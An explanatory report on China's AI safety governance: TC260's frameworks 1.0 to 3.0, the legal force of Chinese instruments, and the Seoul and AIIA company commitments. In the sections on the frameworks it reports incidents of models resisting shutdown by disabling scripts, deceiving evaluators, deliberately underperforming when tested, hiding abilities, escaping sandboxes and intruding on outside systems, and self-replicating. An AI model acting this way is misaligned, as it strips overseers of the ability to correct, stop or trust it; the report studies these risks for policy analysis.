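# Chinese AI safety frameworks and company commitments as evidence of concern about frontier risk

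## Who issued these documents, and what force do they have?

On 9 September 2024 a Chinese standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), published the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (Framework 1.0), a catalogue of AI risks. Most of the entries are familiar, such as biased outputs, leaked data, faked images and automated cyberattacks. Near the end, under ethical risks, Framework 1.0 adds that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. TC260 issued Framework 2.0 in September 2025 and Framework 3.0 in September 2026. Over the same period Chinese AI companies signed safety pledges at home, and a few signed the commitments that governments and companies announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

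Foreign readers disagree about what these documents show. Advocates of cooperation with China take them as a sign that Beijing shares some of the worry about advanced AI, which would give talks something to build on. China hawks answer that such documents are easy to issue, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, sees little willingness in China to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety.

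Before either reading can get far, one has to know who wrote the texts and whether anybody must obey them.

### Frontier risk, loss of control, self-replication

Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, through misuse or loss of control. For example, someone without scientific training could make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. TC260 already listed this danger in 2024.

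Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks by itself) might respond to an operator's order to stop by disabling the shutdown script and continuing to work. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports that individual models have done this. An engineer can still stop such an agent by cutting the power, but the more serious worry is a system that no such measure would stop.

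Self-replication means that an AI system makes working copies of itself without a person's authorisation, for example by copying its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to a rented server and running them there. An engineer installing the same model on a hundred servers is deployment, not self-replication. Self-replication and loss of control are separate dangers, but copies make a system harder to control because switching off one machine no longer stops it.

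Chinese drafters use the phrase "loss of control" for more than AI escaping human direction. Framework 1.0 also applies it to AI systems in traffic or finance that fail after improper use or an outside attack. In Framework 2.0, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, TC260 writes of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Counting the phrase in these texts will therefore overstate how much they have to do with AI escaping human direction.

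### The regulator's side and the ministry's side

The texts come from two separate parts of the Chinese state. The frameworks come from the part under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan and Singer, two China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, call the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, worked on the frameworks with guidance from the CAC. It is formally a committee of the national standards administration (SAC), but Sheehan and Singer count it among the organisations under the CAC.

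A second CAC body, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT-CC), organised the drafting of Framework 2.0, according to the official notice translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The notice for Framework 3.0, reprinted in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), instead lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technical support, along with unnamed research institutes and companies. The Korean outlet OhmyNews, in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, puts the number of participating institutes, universities and firms at 26. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors to Framework 2.0.

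A broad group of experts wrote the frameworks, and the CAC, a powerful regulator, guided the process and published them. The frameworks are therefore decent evidence of what China's AI policy community thinks and of what the CAC is willing to see published. They are weaker evidence of what the Party leadership considers most important, since neither the leadership nor the State Council (China's cabinet) issued them, and Framework 2.0 does not rank its nearly thirty risks by priority.

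The companies' domestic pledges came through bodies linked to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). In December 2024, seventeen companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that MIIT guides. The alliance's secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT that also tests AI models. CAICT has since included frontier risk in its own testing. Its February 2026 safety benchmark covers deception and loss of control, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

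The two sides sometimes act together. In May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planner, issued a joint policy on AI agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which also comes up often in this debate, is a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is not a regulator, and it wrote neither the frameworks nor the pledges. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats its emergence as a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China.

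### From law to pledge

Chinese rules are ranked by legal force, and the texts that foreign readers quote most rank near the bottom. The table lists the instruments from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Must companies comply? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law |
| Regulation or departmental rule | State Council; ministries and agencies such as the CAC | Yes | Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023) |
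| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities, often from a TC260 draft | Yes | Labelling of AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The same authorities | No, unless a law, rule or contract refers to it | Security requirements for generative AI services |
| Technical document of a committee | TC260 | No | Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 |
| Industry pledge | Companies, through an alliance | No | AIIA commitments |

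The Seoul commitments fall outside this hierarchy because they are voluntary promises that companies made at an international summit, and no Chinese authority issued or enforces them. The AIIA commitments are also voluntary, and a signatory that ignores them breaks no law. Signatories might still hesitate to ignore them because the alliance answers to the ministry that oversees their industry, but this is an inference about their incentives.

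The highest-ranking documents contain little about frontier risk. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reads the passage as a policy signal that creates no new obligations for AI developers. The enforceable duties are one level down, in the Interim Measures. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, explains that these also cover training. Providers have obligations about their training data and annotation, and regulators may inspect the data and the algorithms. But the obligations apply to a company because it offers a service to the public in mainland China, so they largely don't cover a laboratory that trains a very capable model and uses it only in-house. Some of the dangers on TC260's list, such as a model that breaks out of its test environment,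 can arise before any public launch.

In Framework 3.0, TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and Zhao points out that it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to continuing access during training.

Documents of this rank probably still have practical force because of how China develops its standards. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but works as a benchmark, which regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. The frameworks also contribute to higher-ranking documents. In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were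 in effect by the autumn. Ten days after Framework 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, which is also non-binding, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

According to Geopolitechs, the CAC was in no hurry to write more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and the yearly framework let it keep its influence through TC260 in the meantime. If so, the frameworks' low rank reflects a choice of method at least as much as a lack of interest.

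Some parts of the frameworks have moved further towards binding rules than others, though. Labelling helps control online content, which has been the motive for most of China's binding AI rules so far. Rules on loss of control are at an earlier stage. China has issued a standard on the identity of AI agents, GB/Z 185-2026, but the "GB/Z" prefix marks it as guidance with no binding force. A mandatory national standard on agent safety was still being drafted in September 2026, according to Outlook India; Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. If it is issued with requirements for human intervention and shutdown, part of what TC260 has so far only recommended will become compulsory.

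### One word for safety and security

The titles of these documents can mislead in English translation because the Chinese word anquan (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", depending on context. In English, AI safety usually suggests preventing accidents and runaway systems, while security suggests hackers, spies and the defence of the state. A Chinese text about anquan may concern any of these, or the policing of political content. TC260's name contains the word as part of the term for "cybersecurity".

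The translators had to choose between "security" and "safety" each time they translated anquan, and their choices vary within a few lines. In the opening principles of Framework 3.0, one Chinese sentence uses the same word, anquan, for the general outlook that China upholds, the thing it weighs equally with development, and the AI risks it wants to prevent. The matching lines in the English version of Framework 1.0 use "security" for the first two and "safety" for the third.

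The heading "AI safety risks" in Framework 1.0 can mislead because it covers more than the risks AI safety researchers study. It also includes threats to "ideological security" from generated content, and the danger that foreign export restrictions will cut off China's supply of chips. Other TC260 texts can mislead in the same way. In September 2025 the committee issued a practice guideline on responding to AI anquan incidents, but Concordia AI notes that it does not explicitly address frontier risks.

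It would be a mistake to dismiss the whole document as censorship because anquan can mean state security. The passage about AI seizing control from humans is about loss of control, whether the title is translated as "safety" or "security." It is safer to judge each entry by the harm it describes than by the label.

### Timeline

The pace has picked up in 2026, and more senior leaders have taken up the subject. *Regulating Open Source*, a briefing from the policy consultancy Trivium China, reports that President Xi Jinping spoke about existential risk from AI at the World AI Conference in July and called for new laws and risk-monitoring systems, while fully supporting AI development.

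| Date | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governments and companies at the AI Seoul Summit | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Framework 1.0 |
| December 2024 | 17 companies in the AIIA | AI Safety Commitments |
| January 2025 | TC260 | Draft plan of AI safety standards |
| February 2025 | Chinese research institutions | Launch of CnAISDA |
| July 2025 | AIIA | Expanded commitments |
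| 15 September 2025 | TC260 and CNCERT-CC | Framework 2.0 |
| 10 February 2026 | CAICT | AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 |
| May 2026 | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Joint policy on AI agents |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Speech at the World AI Conference |
| 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Framework 3.0 |
| 3 November 2026 | NDRC | Announcement of faster AI legislation |

Wang Ruomeng, a senior NDRC official, made the November announcement. According to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, in *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, Wang said the commission was speeding up AI legislation and would draw up safety standards for the whole life of a model, from development to operation. He also said developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, with a transition period to ease the burden on companies. The announcement is a planning agency's statement of intent and is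 not yet binding.

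## What do the 2024 and 2025 frameworks say about loss of control and self-replication?

TC260's Framework 1.0 contains one sentence on the possibility that AI escapes human control, and very little on what to do about it. Framework 2.0 keeps most of that sentence, adds a principle on preventing loss of control and recommends emergency shut-off mechanisms. Framework 3.0, published a year later, describes models that have reportedly already resisted shutdown or deceived their testers. Self-replication has received less attention. Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 mention it, but the main measures they recommend would do little about a model that had already copied itself.

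### The last of 26 risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. Thirteen are "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself, for example from opaque algorithms or poisoned training data. The other thirteen come from how AI is used, and TC260 sorts them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The last entry on the list, 3.2.4(c), is an ethical risk titled "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future".

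The entry lists acquiring resources, self-replication, seizing control, self-awareness and seeking external power. A laboratory can test whether a model can copy itself by giving it access to its own weights and a spare server, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness, which a model would not need in order to copy itself. TC260 defines none of the five and does not mention self-replication anywhere else in the document, so developers who wanted to act on the entry would have to work out for themselves what to look for.

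TC260 does not rank the risks, so last place on the list does not necessarily mean lowest priority. The order runs roughly from flaws in existing algorithms to broad effects on society, so a danger "in the future" would naturally come at the end. The measures TC260 asks for are better evidence of how seriously the drafters took the risk.

TC260 ends Framework 1.0 with a table that pairs each risk with technical countermeasures. The table lists only one for risk 3.2.4(c), countermeasure 4.2.4(b), which recommends "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" for AI systems in key sectors. These sectors are government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety or health. TC260 does not explain what the measures would be.

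The larger problem is that this countermeasure depends on where people use a system rather than what it can do. A hospital's diagnostic software would need emergency controls, but an experimental model in a company's laboratory would not, even if it were far more capable and had just copied itself to a rented server. That is roughly the event the entry describes. TC260 also assigns this countermeasure to the risk that AI will upset the "traditional social order", so it probably did not have runaway AI in mind when it wrote the measure.

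Still, this thin answer is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because the drafters seem to have filled in the whole table loosely. Seventeen of the 26 risks have only one countermeasure, and some of the pairings make little sense. To counter the use of AI in cyberattacks, for example, TC260 lists a mechanism that keeps outsiders from tampering with a model while it runs, which would not protect the victims of someone who uses the model to attack them. To counter general economic and social risks, it lists tracing AI's end uses to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction.

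Section 5.1, which is separate from the technical countermeasures, comes closer to addressing the problem. TC260 proposes to register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as systems in certain industries, and to require safety protection for them from design to maintenance. Such a rule could cover a powerful model before its release, based on its capability. But TC260 does not give a figure for the threshold, name the authority that would keep the register, or specify what a developer would have to show. The table also lists this proposal against all thirteen application risks, together with general measures such as training more safety specialists and cooperating with other countries.

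The rest of Framework 1.0's guidance on human control is mostly for users. TC260 tells organisations in key sectors to keep AI under human authorisation and to be able to return quickly to manual methods after an accident. It tells developers to test models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and to develop "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" that keep value and ethical risks controllable. Alignment means making a model's behaviour fit human values. The guideline starts from bias in models and data, so reading it as advice to prevent runaway AI is a stretch, even though TC260 lists runaway AI under ethical risks.

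TC260 treats the misuse of AI for weapons more practically. In entry 3.2.2(c), it warns that AI could greatly lower the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Elsewhere, it recommends that developers keep sensitive weapons data out of training, remove features that people might abuse, and better trace what customers use a system for. A company would know how to begin on each of these measures, but not on preventing AI from seizing control.

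### What changed in 2025

TC260 explains in the preface to Framework 2.0 that AI had advanced "beyond expectation", according to Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, in China Daily. The committee was referring to reasoning models, which had become much better at intellectual tasks, and small open models, which had made it much easier for people to run AI systems themselves.

| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
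|---|---|---|
| Place of AI escaping human control | Last of the ethical risks from applying AI | In a new category, derivative risks |
| What might bring it about | "Fast development" of AI | Sudden "leaps" in intelligence |
| Principle on loss of control | None | Yes |
| Countermeasures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, final decisions for humans |
| Grading | Proposal to grade systems and register those above a threshold | Five risk grades, based on three factors |
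| Weapons | AI lowers the skill that non-experts need | Adds how models come to hold the knowledge |
| Open models | Flaws in a foundation model pass to models built on it | Adds that criminals can train "malicious models" |

The 2025 framework's passage on AI seizing control mostly repeats the 2024 one. The version that Jiang quotes lists the same five dangers, but TC260 added that they could come with sudden, "beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence". If AI becomes more dangerous gradually, a committee that updates its advice every September has a fair chance of keeping up. After a sudden leap, the safeguards that would help are mostly the ones that developers had already put in place.

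Jiang's version also contains the hedge that such leaps "cannot be excluded", which is missing from the English text of Framework 1.0. This difference is not reliable evidence that TC260 had become less sure or more worried since 2024, because the English versions are too unreliable for such detailed comparisons. A translator can easily turn "one cannot exclude that AI will" into "there is a risk of AI", so the hedge may well have been in the Chinese text of Framework 1.0.

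The English wording of other passages also varies. In Jiang's version, extremists use AI to acquire "relevant know-how" about weapons, while the version that Sheehan and Singer quote has "relevant knowledge" and a different sentence structure. TC260 itself translates one Chinese term two ways in the contents list of Framework 3.0, as "secondary" risks in one heading and "derivative" risks in another. The clause about leaps more likely reflects a real change in the Chinese text, since a translator is unlikely to have dropped a whole idea.

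A comparison published by Geopolitechs also gets the categories wrong. It says Framework 1.0 has three categories of risk, and gives job losses, the electricity use of data centres and self-aware AI as examples of derivative risks. But Framework 1.0 has only inherent and application risks, and does not mention electricity. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, correctly describes derivative risks as new in 2.0. This category covers AI's wider effects on society and the environment. The risk of AI escaping human control moved into it, but so did other ethical risks, including the amplification of bias. The move alone is therefore poor evidence that TC260 had given loss of control a higher priority.

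The principle TC260 added in 2025, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, is better evidence of concern about frontier risk. The four principles in Framework 1.0 cover prudence, agile governance, combining technology with management, and international cooperation. The principles come first and apply to the rest of the framework, so loss of control was no longer just one entry on a long list. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Jiang cites, explains that the new principle concerns runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development.

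That is Hong's reading, but TC260 had also used the term in version 1.0 for failures of AI systems in traffic or finance. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security research centre CISS, notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control for AI. It distinguishes between a thing no longer working according to its rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to steer and manage it. A principle on "preventing loss of control" can cover both, and companies could largely follow it by making ordinary products more reliable.

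### Stopping a system that has copies

Framework 2.0 adds an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, which lists human control first. In the text Sheehan and Singer quote, TC260 asks for a human control system at "critical stages", so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For example, an AI agent at a bank might prepare a large transfer but wait for an employee to approve it. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that users should also keep the final decision under the official joint policy on agents of May 2026.

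According to OhmyNews, TC260's principles of trustworthy AI in the 2026 version of this appendix also include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These are diplomatic demands rather than requirements for human control, and a model could meet them while being quite unsafe.

For loss of control itself, TC260 suggests in Framework 2.0 "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations", as Sheehan and Singer report. A circuit breaker, in general usage, cuts a system off automatically when it crosses a preset limit, for example by suddenly sending thousands of requests to outside servers. One-click control would let an operator stop the system with a single command. This is a clear improvement on the emergency measures that TC260 left undefined in 1.0, because engineers can build and test such mechanisms.

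However, an emergency stop works only if the system does not interfere with it and the operator can reach every machine where the system is running. Framework 3.0 cites reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, and the operator could not reach a copy on a server outside the company. To prevent such copies, developers would have to test whether a model can replicate itself and restrict its access to its own weights and to outside networks. They would also need a way to find copies that got out anyway, perhaps with help from the companies that rent out servers. Circuit breakers do none of this, although TC260 names self-replication as one of the dangers.

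The grading system has a related gap in how it treats models that companies use only internally. TC260 had only raised the idea of grading AI systems in Framework 1.0. Framework 2.0 distinguishes five levels of risk, which SESEC gives as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on a system's intelligence and on the setting and scale of its use. Intelligence bears most directly on frontier risk. The other two factors depend on deployment, so a very capable model that a company uses only in its own laboratory might appear low-risk on both.

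Whether it would get a low grade depends on how regulators weigh the factors. Sheehan and Singer find the grading system rather high-level and bureaucratic, and they report that TC260 wants sector regulators to adapt it. That makes sense for a medical or financial product, but a general-purpose model in a laboratory belongs to no sector. The official announcement, in Geopolitechs' translation, describes TC260's work on grading as "exploring", so the drafters may have regarded it as a first attempt.

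Framework 2.0 has over 30 guidelines for the stages of an AI system's life, from research to everyday use. One is version rollback, which lets a developer return to an earlier version of a model. TC260 had already asked for this in 1.0, at least for commercial products, although Geopolitechs gives it as an example of the new detail in 2.0. Rollback is useful when an update makes a model behave badly, but like a circuit breaker, it does nothing about copies that the developer doesn't control.

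### Weapons knowledge and open models

TC260's Framework 2.0 warns about weapons in more detail than 1.0 does. According to Jiang, the committee explains that developers often train models on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up documents and drawing on them to answer. Extremists or terrorists could use such systems to acquire know-how, and even to design and make weapons.

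One of the countermeasures is to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. Sheehan and Singer quote the wording, which is almost identical to that of Framework 1.0, so the measure is older than the explanation. It also covers only half of the explanation, because a system that looks things up can find a document that was never in its training data. To prevent this, a developer would need to control what the system may retrieve, or check its answers before users see them.

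TC260 also says more about open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. In 1.0 it warned that flaws in a foundation model (a general model that others adapt for their own products) would pass to the models built on it, and in the section on supply chains it encouraged developers to share AI technology under open-source terms. In 2.0 it adds that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer consider the acknowledgement significant but the response unsatisfying, since TC260 proposes only a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from foundation models and open models. Such an assessment would help an honest company understand what it is building on, but it would not hinder a criminal who retrains the model to remove its safeguards.

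Open release also complicates TC260's recommendations on emergency stops, because a developer cannot shut down copies of a model that other people run on their own machines. This can happen without the model escaping, since the company released the copies itself. The problem affects Chinese companies in particular, as they have increasingly promoted open-weight models while their leading American rivals keep their weights private, The Standard notes.

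In Framework 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of an open model, and that nobody can update or repair all the copies at once. In the same entry, it criticises closed models because a single company designs their safety mechanisms and outsiders have trouble auditing them. Wen Yuheng told China Daily that the new version calls for stronger management of safety in open-source AI.

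### Framework 3.0 and the reported incidents

In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own development, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. In this process, AI helps to produce better AI, which then helps with the next round. TC260 calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control. In 2025 the committee had written about a leap that might happen some day, but by 2026 it thought the process had begun.

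The list of risks changed even more. Its fourth entry, 2.1.1(d), covers models that break rules to complete a task. Such a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around security measures, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 moved the unauthorised acquisition of resources from the very end of the list in 1.0, next to self-awareness and a struggle for power, to near the beginning in 3.0, among the inherent risks of models. The 3.0 entry doesn't require self-awareness or a wish for power to explain this behaviour. That makes it more useful to developers, who can test whether a model breaks rules under pressure to finish a job without first settling whether it is conscious.

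Besides the models that resisted shutdown, TC260's examples in a box beside the entry include models that noticed they were being evaluated and then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others exploited flaws in their test environment, broke out and intruded into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no company or study. The box is therefore evidence that the drafters follow such reports and take them seriously, but not independent evidence that the incidents happened as described.

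The break-outs resemble a July 2026 incident, mentioned by The Standard, in which OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models. Officials voiced the same concern as the experts who drafted Framework 3.0. On 1 September, two weeks before its release, senior CAC official Wang Lihong warned about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems. The day after the release, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited the framework while calling for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

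Under cybersecurity, TC260 also says that an agent with a legitimate goal may overstep the rules, plan an attack by itself and carry it out. In severe cases, this could cause widespread incidents without warning. TC260 explains that companies give agents access to networks and files and let them run programs, so a mistake in an agent's reasoning can lead directly to a real action if the restrictions, isolation and monitoring are too weak.

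The principles have also become broader. In Framework 1.0, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. In Framework 3.0, it added human survival and development to that list and called for active research into shared norms for catastrophic AI risks. The principle on preventing loss of control now specifically mentions agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and it calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the opening lines still describe the innovative development of AI as the first priority, much as they did in 2024.

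TC260 still lists AI escaping human control as a derivative risk, but neither entry 2.1.1(d) nor its box mentions self-replication. Judging by the contents list, technical countermeasures take up about six pages of the Chinese text, and about one of those covers derivative risks. A separate appendix on managing the risks of agents is nine pages long.

The appendix contains the most practical advice so far on keeping control of an agent. OhmyNews reports that TC260 wants every agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and wants a person to approve high-risk operations. When retiring an agent, the operator should revoke its credentials and stop any processes still running. These steps would make self-replication harder. An agent with few permissions will have trouble renting a server, and a proper clean-up would remove leftover copies from the operator's own machines,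 though not copies already running elsewhere.

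## What did Chinese companies promise, at home and in Seoul?

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to decide in advance what level of risk from their models would be intolerable, and to stop developing a model if they could not bring its risks below that level. Only three Chinese companies have signed. Seventeen signed the AIIA commitments of December 2024, which cover safety teams, testing, data protection and research. Those commitments do not include a promise to stop developing a model if its risks are too high.

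### Thresholds and the promise to halt

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

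The signatories' main promise was to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. Each company also has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples. A company might decide, for instance, that it would not tolerate a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. It would then test its models for this ability and track how close they come. Companies may base a threshold on a model's abilities, the estimated risk or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed it.

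Signatories promise to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the risk remaining after all safeguards is below these thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve this, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The word "develop" matters because China's binding rules largely leave out models that a company uses only in-house. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A company that took this seriously would have to consider stopping development long before it had a product to launch.

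The companies also promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. This document, usually called a frontier safety framework, sets out which capabilities a developer considers too dangerous and what it will do when a model nears them. Signatories may withhold details from the public that would increase the risk or give away too many commercial secrets, but they should still share them with trusted parties, including their home government. They also have to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as academics or public authorities play in checking their work.

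A reluctant company can comply with the commitments while doing little. It chooses its own thresholds, so it can set them where no model is likely to reach them. It can also change its approach later if it explains why. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A Chinese developer whose best model trailed the American leaders could therefore argue that it had nothing to report yet.

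The Seoul commitments also refer only to "severe risks" and name no particular danger, such as weapons, loss of control or self-replication. A Chinese company's signature therefore shows that it accepted a method for dealing with severe risks, but not which risks it had in mind.

### Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company originally listed in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). At the time, the start-up ranked third among companies selling language models to Chinese businesses. In its press release for the summit, the UK government stressed that leading companies "including from China and the UAE" had agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

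The organisers wanted more Chinese companies to take part, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that they approached Chinese companies before the summit. He thinks the companies' absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest, but he gives no other explanation.

On 7 February 2025 the British government added four companies to the list, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported. Nvidia and the California start-up Magic were American, and MiniMax and 01.AI were Chinese. MiniMax makes chatbots that play characters, as well as models for text, images and sound. Kai-Fu Lee, a former executive at Google and Microsoft, founded 01.AI, which specialises in open-source language models.

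The Paris summit, and with it the deadline for publishing a safety framework, was three days away. The text has no separate date for companies that joined late, so MiniMax and 01.AI either had a weekend to publish or signed without a clear deadline. (By October 2025 none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, according to Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.)

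The British government's page lists no additions after that day. China's largest technology companies, such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, have not signed. Neither has DeepSeek, the start-up whose cheap and capable open model had surprised foreign observers a few weeks earlier. The Seoul list is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese industry as a whole is willing to promise.

### Seventeen companies, six commitments

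Many more Chinese companies signed the AIIA commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) dates the signing to 24 December 2024 and calls it the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. The full English text is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

The list of signatories in the English copy is hard to use because it gives the companies' registered names, some of them translated literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Xiyu". ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed through its cloud unit, Volcano Engine. Under their familiar names, the seventeen are:

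- **Large technology companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent
- **Language-model start-ups:** DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI
- **Older AI companies:** SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm
- **Cybersecurity:** 360
- **State telecom operators:** China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary) and China Mobile

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is the most notable company missing from both the Seoul list and the AIIA's original one. By early 2025, Singer counted it among the Chinese developers competing with OpenAI's reasoning models. In August 2026, Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to researchers cited by The Standard.

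Under Commitment I, companies name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams and manage risks from development to deployment. They also promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". This loose promise is the closest the AIIA signatories come to thresholds. The commitment does not define a baseline or explain what a company should do when a model falls short of one. The Chinese wording means baselines that fit actual needs, which leaves each company to decide what it needs. A telecom operator, for example, could satisfy it by limiting how often its customer-service bot gives wrong answers.

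In Commitment II, companies promise to red-team a model before releasing or updating it, which means having experts attack it to find its weaknesses. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are sensible tests for a product that a hospital or bank might buy, but a model could pass all of them and still help someone make a nerve agent, because the commitment does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or a model's ability to act on its own.

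Commitments III and IV cover data and infrastructure. Companies promise to detect poisoned training data, encrypt the data they handle in operation and control who has access to it. They also promise to test their systems regularly for security holes and to prepare for incidents. Most of this is ordinary cybersecurity, which is good practice even for a company with no interest in frontier risk. Some of it might still help with frontier risk, because a company that monitors its servers closely is more likely to notice a model doing something there without permission.

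In Commitment V, the companies promise to disclose their safety measures and tell the public about a model's capabilities, limitations and potential risks, for example in its documentation or terms of service. The commitment doesn't require them to publish a safety framework and sets no deadline.

Commitment VI, on research, contains the only reference to AI that people cannot control. Signatories promise to assess risks, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements", in new fields of application such as agents and embodied intelligence (AI that operates a robot or other body). "Uncontrollable elements" could equally mean an agent that resists shutdown or a delivery robot that drives into traffic. The companies promise only to study these elements and share what they find.

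In the preamble, the signatories warn that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". They also present safety as a way to support "high-quality development", and none of the commitments would require a company to slow down.

### The revision of July 2025

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, presented a new version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Its head, Yu Xiaohui, released it with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and other institutions, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), a report for a Chinese technology site. The new version was issued in the name of CnAISDA's members, with CAICT still in charge of the work.

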